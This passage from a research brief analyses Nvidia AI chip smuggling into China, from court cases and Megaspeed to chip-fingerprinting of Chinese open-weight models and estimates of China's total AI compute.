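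These cases all involved a buyer with plausible papers, a country to which exports needed no licence at the time, and false descriptions of the goods or their destination. But investigators may be better at finding this kind of scheme than others, so the smuggling they miss may not follow the same pattern.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. In 2024 the American government began investigating whether the company had diverted Nvidia chips. In June 2025 Commerce Department investigators and Singaporean police inspected its premises and questioned its chair, Alice Huang. The Korea Times reports that Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her but barred her from returning. Singaporean authorities are still investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its servers.

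The strongest published evidence is a difference between two counts. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

An unaccounted-for chip could be in China, but it could also be in a warehouse, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or with a lawful buyer elsewhere. Epoch AI therefore models the number diverted as anywhere from zero to 50,000. Tom's Hardware cites a later press report that put the amount smuggled at $7.5 billion, or about 240,000 chips. That is far more than the 136,000 Bloomberg counted in all of Megaspeed's imports, though the newer report may cover more companies or a longer period.

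Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. Nvidia's failure to find proof is therefore weak evidence that no smuggling occurred.

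Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025. A New York Times investigation, published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found from shipping records that more than $800 million worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed over the next eight months. The New York Times concluded that Nvidia had at times flouted its own list. Megaspeed also bought from a server maker, Aivres, so a ban on Nvidia's direct sales might not have cut off its supply.

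American officials suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing calls groundless. Her affair with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, bears on diversion because he did not report the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government while Nvidia was supplying her company. It is not evidence that any particular chip reached China.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the official reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The department can list a company on that basis without proving that it smuggled anything.

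Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, argued that the listing would do little because it lacked a provision covering foreign-made goods. Most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, the gap affects only weaker chips, and the listing still matters because officials will refuse Megaspeed's licence applications by default.

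### Reports on Chinese buyers

Court cases usually trace chips only as far as an intermediary or a border, so they provide little evidence about who uses them. In the best-known press report on that question, The Information cited unnamed sources who said DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), intermediaries installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited until server companies had inspected the sites, then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China.

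The Cipher Brief puts the number in the thousands and quotes Nvidia's reply that it had seen "no substantiation" of phantom data centres built to deceive it. The reported method is plausible because it would defeat a one-time inspection. But the claim about DeepSeek depends on anonymous sources, and neither account names a data centre or shipment that others could check.

Chinese public records offer firmer evidence, but about much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. These purchases can appear in public documents because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips restricted by the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions'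 worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* adds that C4ADS counted only chips named in the records. It also traced $13.4 million worth of chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025.

Monitoring software provides another kind of evidence. Data-centre operators use an Nvidia program to check the health of their machines, and some leave it open to the internet without a password. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 B300s this way on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, but it could not tell where the machines physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Most careful operators would not leave the program exposed, so such searches can show that some chips are in use but not how many there are in total.

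### How analysts estimate the total

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. The first uses indictments and press investigations of chips that left lawful supply chains. The second uses reports on how many black-market dealers there are in China and how much they sell. In principle the two estimates should match, because every smuggled chip must leave a lawful supply chain and reach someone in China.

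The known cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents:

| Source of allegation | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All other cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the computing power. If the missing Megaspeed chips were found in Malaysia, the known total would fall by about 40%.

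Epoch AI's market-side estimate uses an earlier method, which multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed that each dealer sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and raised the upper end for April to July 2025, when Washington had blocked the H20. The Financial Times reported that black-market sales exceeded $1 billion in those months, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth.

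Epoch AI then ran simulations that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain number and recorded the resulting totals. All figures below are in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known diversion cases, adjusted | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Black market in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged draws from the two methods. Averaging reduces error if their errors are unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Both use the same five cases, and the servers in the Financial Times report may overlap with those in the Super Micro indictment. The combined interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

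Epoch AI says it is "almost certain" the true figure exceeds 300,000. On the intelligence community's scale, that phrase means at least 95%. Epoch AI's interval leaves a 5% chance the total is below 290,000, so "very likely" would fit its result better.

#### Why prosecutions do not reveal the total

To get from known cases to a total, an analyst must divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that comes to light:

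total smuggled = known cases × share of the allegations that is true ÷ detection rate

A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation shows how much depends on that rate. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The middle of each range gives about 106,000 and 55,000 H100-equivalents. Adding 30,000 for the other cases makes 191,000. Epoch AI also makes a general allowance for inaccurate reports, with a middle value of 80%, which reduces the known amount to 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

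| Detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The same court cases are compatible with smuggling totals that differ by a factor of eight, depending on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Epoch AI's central value for that share is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, of which investigators detect about 25% and 33% respectively. It expects a higher detection rate than for drug smuggling because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. The report gives a range of 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a footnote, and this discrepancy affects the low end of the estimated total more than the high end.

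A change in the number of prosecutions does not show whether smuggling is rising or falling. Suppose smugglers move 200,000 chips in one year and investigators find 20% of them, or 40,000. The next year smugglers move 150,000 chips, but a larger team of investigators finds 40%, or 60,000. The number of chips found has risen by half, even though smuggling has fallen by a quarter.

#### Comparison with earlier estimates

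The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the first widely used estimate in June 2025. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the think tank put the number smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers relied on reports from six news outlets and found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips. They modelled both small purchases through shell companies and large ones through cloud companies that re-export some of their chips. ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI sets the results beside its own:

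| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips (CNAS), equal to 103,000 H100s | 169,000 chips, equal to 159,000 H100s |
| 2025 | 216,000 chips (ChinaTalk), equal to 312,000 H100s | 280,000 chips, equal to 480,000 H100s |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in numbers of chips, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved newer chips. CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips covers one year, while Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents measures computing power over two years, so the two are not directly comparable. The estimates broadly agree on chip numbers, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI based much of its market model on CNAS's method.

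Trade statistics are a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. The unexplained $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips at the average price implied by Epoch AI's Super Micro figures. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may have contained no restricted chips. Still, the mismatch makes it less likely that smuggling amounts to only a few thousand chips a year.

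#### Where the figure of 2 million comes from

Epoch AI's study gives a median of 466,000 chips, and the top of its interval is about 1.1 million. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*, which retells a TechCrunch article, credits Epoch AI with a much higher figure of around 2 million advanced chips for 2024 and 2025, which the study does not support.

The figure may come from a mix-up with a different estimate. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware converted this into chips by dividing by the rated power of one chip:

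- 1.5 gigawatts ÷ 700 watts per H200 = 2.1 million chips
- 1.5 gigawatts ÷ 1,000 watts per B200 = 1.5 million chips.

SemiAnalysis did not publish the number of chips, the mix of models or how it measured power. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes servers and cooling, at about 1.5 kilowatts per Hopper chip, it corresponds to 1 million H200s. If it covers only the chips and they are all B200s, their computing power equals that of about 3.8 million H100s. The SemiAnalysis estimate may also include 2026, while Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025.

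SemiAnalysis claims that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. If so, there is an official estimate well above Epoch AI's median. The drafters of an intelligence assessment could ask to see it, and should first ask what mix of chips it assumes.

### Nvidia's denials and its December 2026 acknowledgement

Until recently Nvidia dismissed reports of smuggling. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Jensen Huang said in 2025. He argued that Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tonnes and that smugglers would lose access to parts and repairs. The Taiwanese indictment shows how smugglers could handle the weight. One defendant texted to ask that the driver bring a forklift, and the group used ships, aircraft and lorries.

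At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang changed his position and said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and could not follow chips resold by its "customers' customers' customer". The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it went against Nvidia's interest. But Huang gave no number, so it does little to narrow the estimates.

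Huang also testified that he had known about the American investigation into Megaspeed since 2024, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The investigation is not proof, but it was relevant, and his flat denial in 2025 omitted it. Analysts should therefore give little weight to a supplier's general assurance and ask for its inspection records.

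Those records may be thin. The New York Times found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on global trade compliance. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to certify how they will use them and to accept visits. GZERO Media notes that local salespeople, who had an incentive to approve the sale, often made these visits. Daniel Newman, a technology analyst, told the Times that regulators shared the blame, because in this industry "checking the box was sufficient".

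In October 2026 Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and said that diversion in recent court cases amounted to less than 0.5%. Epoch AI's median estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The figures differ partly because Nvidia counted only cases that had reached court. A worldwide percentage is the wrong measure here, because a small share of global supply can be a large share of what China has.

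On 30 November Nvidia announced it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require some data centres outside the United States to run software that reports where their chips are. It also told manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said Nvidia itself was not the target of any existing national security investigation.

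### The capacity to enforce the rules

BIS has to police the world's AI chip trade with modest resources. Its budget was $191 million when CNAS reviewed it in 2025, including about $55 million for export enforcement. The $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1 was about 45 times the yearly enforcement budget. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three deals reported in the press. The White House requested $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, an increase of 64%.

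David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in February 2026 that the government was stepping up its work against smuggling (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The Justice Department also set up a task force on AI-related crime in November.

Policy choices as well as limited resources can slow enforcement, so a larger budget would not prevent every delay. BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but did not add it to the Entity List until 17 months later. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had added no companies to the list since October 2025. It cites a Reuters report that officials had held off on listing DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT.

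CNAS proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled chips. It also suggested paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, which could help in cases like Super Micro's, where insiders knew the records were false. CNAS recommended that intelligence agencies make evidence on export violations a top collection priority. Inventories from Chinese data centres would be especially useful, because they could reveal smuggled chips even when the smuggling route is unknown.

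### Checking where chips are

Location verification would let the owner of a chip prove that it is not in China. In one method, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. The computer then measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

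greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a computer in Singapore queries a chip and receives the reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

This would have detected the dummy servers, which could not have responded. It would also improve on one-off inspections, because a data centre dismantled a month after one would stop responding. The Chip Security Act, which would require such checks, has bipartisan support but has not become law.

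In location verification, a slow or missing reply might mean that a chip is in China, but the chip might also be broken, switched off or on a slow connection. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place. Chips already in China would not take part. Verification also doesn't identify who is using a chip, so chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese lab would pass.

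Even an imperfect system could give a direct estimate of diversion through a country such as Malaysia, whereas current estimates rely on guessing how much smuggling the police detect. If inspectors chose 1,000 chips at random from all those exported to Malaysia and could not locate 30 of them, about 3% of the exported chips would be untraceable, give or take one percentage point. Inspectors could then visit the owners of those 30 to find out which chips were in broken machines and which had been diverted.

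## Which chips trained China's models, and how much compute does China have in all?

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the payments company Ant Group probably trained their newest open-weight models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no supplier may send to a Chinese company without an American licence. The strongest evidence comes from the model files. Published figures for all of China add up to about 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much they rent.

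### How starting values reveal a chip

Developers seldom disclose their training hardware, as Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found in a check of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models in May 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has found a way to infer the hardware from a model's published weights. His non-profit group, Unemployment Labs, released the results on 12 November 2026 in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

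Before training, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. It calculates them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. A GPU divides this work among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread writes its own series of numbers to evenly spaced positions in the weights.

In DePue's small example of the effect, if 48 workers share the job, worker 1 fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. If 40 workers share it, worker 1 fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. The worker writes the same numbers both times, but only the first lands in the same box. As a result, only boxes 1 to 40 end up with the same contents, or 6% of the values in the example, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026).

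Real chips have far more workers. In PyTorch, the most widely used training software, a large job runs 2,048 threads on each of the chip's processing units, so the number of units determines the layout:

| Chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training then changes nearly all the weights. But a model's vocabulary usually includes some tokens that never appear in the training text, and the rows of weights for those tokens stay close to their starting values. Most other weights keep only a faint statistical resemblance to theirs.

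DePue looked for the seed and layout that best reproduced these traces, then tested the winning combination on weights he had kept out of the search. He tried about 6 trillion combinations, and with that many attempts some will fit well by luck. Statisticians measure such a fit in sigma, the number of standard deviations above an average random result. The best of N random attempts should reach about

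√(2 × ln N) = √(2 × ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7 sigma

DePue allows for 8. His strongest results for the six Blackwell models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test he reports reached 20 sigma.

### Tests on known models and physical chips

The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which showed the 152-unit layout of the GB200, the chip Nvidia says it used for part of the training.

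DePue also ran the software on real chips. DeepSeek had used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, so he could compare the two models directly. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in V3. A B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows in V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows and that changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows he tested.

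Six models from four labs fit Blackwell, and all four labs had used Hopper before:

| Lab | Last main model that fits Hopper | Models that fit Blackwell | Blackwell type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
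| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

The newest models DePue could analyze from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun are still consistent with training on Hopper chips. If the Z.ai models include GLM-5.2, a lab using older chips beat DeepSeek V4-Pro by about 3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Blackwell chips would then help a Chinese lab, but it wouldn't need them to stay near the frontier.

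DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he does not name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that in mid-November the public code covered five sets of weights, but not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. An intelligence agency could do so cheaply, with only the downloadable weights and a few rented GPUs.

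### What the fingerprints leave open

The fingerprint identifies only the chip that created the starting values. A lab could create them on one Blackwell server and then train on thousands of older chips, but this would add a step with no obvious benefit. In the 24 known cases, the chip that created the values matched hardware the developer had named. The four labs therefore likely trained these models on Blackwell.

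Models can also inherit fingerprints from earlier models. Moonshot made Kimi K2.7-Code from Hopper-era weights, but the fingerprint of one small part is consistent with the B200 or B300. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training, so the six models may come from only five large training runs.

AMD's MI300X, which has 304 processing units, produced the same layouts as Nvidia's Blackwell when DePue switched on only 148 or 152 of them. To tell the two makers' chips apart, he used a slight difference in how they round one calculation. In V4-Flash, he found 377 surviving values for which the chips give different results. Nvidia's results matched 363 of these values and AMD's matched none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a lab would have had to set up its whole cluster in the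 same unusual way, with about half of each chip's units switched off. The MI300X also needs an American licence for export to China, so the hardware would be restricted even if AMD had supplied it.

The method works only on models with open weights and a recognisable trace. DePue found no trace in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and no Nvidia trace in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on other chips. A missing trace is weak evidence of Chinese hardware, because different software or longer training could also remove it. Labs that want to hide their chips can now overwrite the unused rows before publishing a model, so the method may work less well on future releases.

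Other evidence suggests that Chinese chips still play only a small part in training. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the main training of large ones. Z.ai says it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but Hugging Face's survey of disclosed hardware found no other notable lab that reported training on Huawei's Ascend.

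### The White House accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training on restricted chips. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports separate claims that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and that it had accessed GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The Reuters version, AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, combines these into one claim, that Moonshot used the acquired servers in Thailand.

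Moonshot needed a licence to acquire such servers in any country, but renting time on a Thai company's servers still appeared lawful in July.

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable for K3, using an internal platform that switched between several access methods to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded". Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the accusation.

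DePue later concluded that K3's chip was a GB200 or GB300, which fits the official account. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Kratsios relied on American intelligence sources. DePue used only public weights, so the two are unlikely to share an error. Together they make it very likely that Moonshot had access to this class of chip. They do not show how it got access, because K3's weights would look the same whether Moonshot had rented the chips in Thailand or smuggled them into China. The fingerprint is also not evidence for or against the distillation claim.

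In February a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, and The Information reported in December 2025 that the company had about 2,000 Blackwells, according to Kasanmascheff. The fingerprints support the claim about the chip type. They also show two different layouts in V4-Flash and V4-Pro, so DeepSeek probably had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system.

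### How much compute one model took

An analyst who knows the size of a cluster can calculate the compute of a training run:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 3,000 of them run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, the total is

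3,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly twice the estimate for V4-Pro and more than five times the one for V3. The result would range from 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 25% utilisation to 2.4 × 10²⁵ at 45%.

DePue instead estimated each model's training compute from its size and training data, then calculated how many chips it would take to finish training in two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

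| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |

For Kimi K3, either 3,000 chips for two months or 2,000 chips for three months would give about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The 1.8 × 10²⁵ figure would require 3,000 chips for three months.

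The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. This supports the assumption of 35% utilisation on Hopper chips, but a lab new to Blackwell could get lower utilisation. A lab that trained in eight-bit numbers could need about half as many chips, since each chip can do up to twice as many operations a second in that format. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in the counts.

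Some press reports give higher numbers. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs. Unemployment Labs revised its report on the day of publication, and the higher figures probably come from an earlier version. The best estimates in the revised text add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips.

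DePue derives a price of $70,000 a chip from a press report about a ByteDance project in Malaysia. At that price, the largest cluster would cost $150 million to $200 million. The ByteDance project alone involves about 36,000 Blackwells, at least 12 times his best estimate for Kimi K3.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on the numerical precision used to compare speeds. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and a Blackwell chip 2.25 × 10¹⁵, so a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.3 H100s and a cluster of 3,000 as about 6,800. By total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules, a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s because its high speed on four-bit numbers raises its score.

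Raw speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs finished models. Epoch AI has an index for running agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones, which makes memory and links between chips as important as calculation. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as one H200. A Chinese company with 2,300 H200s and an American one with 1,000 GB300s would be equal in H100-equivalents, but on Epoch AI's index the American company could serve about 3.5 times as many agents.

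In a test with Kimi K3, a GB300 performed only about half as well as the index predicted, so the real advantage may differ. Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's computing power by mid-2026 but nearly three-quarters of its capacity for running agents. China has a smaller share of those chips than the United States does, so a comparison in H100-equivalents probably understates the American lead in running agents.

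### Adding up China's compute

The total that Chinese firms can use by the end of 2026 has four parts:

available compute = domestic chips + licensed imports + diverted chips + rented chips

Estimating China's total compute means combining published estimates that cover different periods. Epoch AI wrote in April that the chips in known diversion cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equalled roughly a quarter of what China had made itself or bought lawfully by the end of 2025. This implies that China had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from domestic production and lawful purchases, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3 million because of rounding alone.

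For domestic production in 2026, the table uses three estimates of Huawei's output (235,000, 606,000 and 880,000) and adds 50% to each for other Chinese designers. There is no published estimate of diversion in 2026, so the table uses three assumed rates of smuggling: Epoch AI's estimated pace for 2024 (low), the 2025 pace (middle) and double the 2025 pace (high).

| Source (millions of H100-equivalents) | Low | Middle | High |
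|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips and lawful imports, to end of 2025 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Domestic production, 2026 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Licensed H200s and similar chips, 2026 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Diverted chips, to end of 2025 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Diverted chips, 2026 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 4.2 | 8.1 |

The middle figure for rented chips is the Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026, as given in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The high figure is the Institute's forecast for the end of 2027, which is generous for 2026. The low figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which sets the upper limit at about 9 million. That limit is an estimate of the most that Chinese firms could rent, so it is weak evidence of how much they do rent.

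The six amounts are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest. If the errors are independent, an analyst can combine them by squaring each amount's distance from its middle estimate, adding the squares and taking the square root. The total then runs from about 3.4 to 6.3 million. By the same method, rented chips account for nearly 60% of the uncertainty and diverted chips for about 30%. If the high figure for rented chips were 9 million, they would account for about 95% of it.

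Records from cloud companies would therefore improve the total much more than better estimates of Huawei's production would. The total also includes broken and idle chips, and does not account for weak software or slow memory in Chinese chips.

Licensed imports now contribute almost nothing, but a policy change could make them the largest source. If suppliers delivered all 3.4 million chips they asked to ship, the middle total would rise from 4.2 million to at least 7.6 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of four-bit calculations.

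### Checks against published totals

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The comparable figure from the table, which combines the amounts to the end of 2025 with the rented chips, is also 2.8 million. For late 2026, the Institute for Progress estimates 4.6 million, close to the table's 4.2 million. This agreement shows that the table's total is reasonable, but the estimates rely on some of the same evidence and so could share errors, especially on smuggling.

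In a follow-up, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, ChinaTalk tried to check its figure by estimating how much compute China's AI workloads need, and again got about 2.8 million. The agreement adds little support because the author had already seen a colleague's supply figure and said this method involved more guesswork.

A Chinese figure offers a more useful comparison. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports that a national computing conference put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured on 16-bit numbers. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, so

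788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 800,000 H100-equivalents

IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the 1.1 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for domestic and legally imported chips. One explanation is that the Chinese statistics leave out smuggled chips. They may also leave out private data centres or include old hardware, so an analyst would need to know how the conference compiled its figure before using it to estimate smuggling.

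### The American lead

The United States has about five to 16 times as much compute as China, depending on the measure. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, citing Epoch AI, puts the American share of the computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026 at about 72% and China's at under 10%, a ratio of more than seven to one. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its chips were much weaker on average. The American share of new supply rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

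These shares are based on where the hardware went, so they omit what Chinese firms rent outside China. When ChinaTalk made its estimate, Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents. An American share of 72% would be 14.4 million, and a Chinese share of 10% would be 2 million. If Chinese firms rented another 1 million in Malaysia and other third countries, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 7.2 to 4.8.

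The Institute for Progress gives a ratio of about 16 to one for training compute alone. That figure is more relevant to the race to build frontier models, while the 4.8 to one ratio for total compute is more relevant to how many customers each country can serve.

Individual American companies also have more compute than China does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total at the time. Google DeepMind, one of its divisions, used between 1 and 2.5 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

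Yet one strong model needs a tiny part of the national supply. A cluster of 3,000 Blackwells provides about one six-hundredth of the compute of 4.2 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese lab can therefore follow the frontier with a few thousand good chips, even when the country is short of them. The shortage limits how many experiments labs can run before training a model, how many labs can train large models at once, and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

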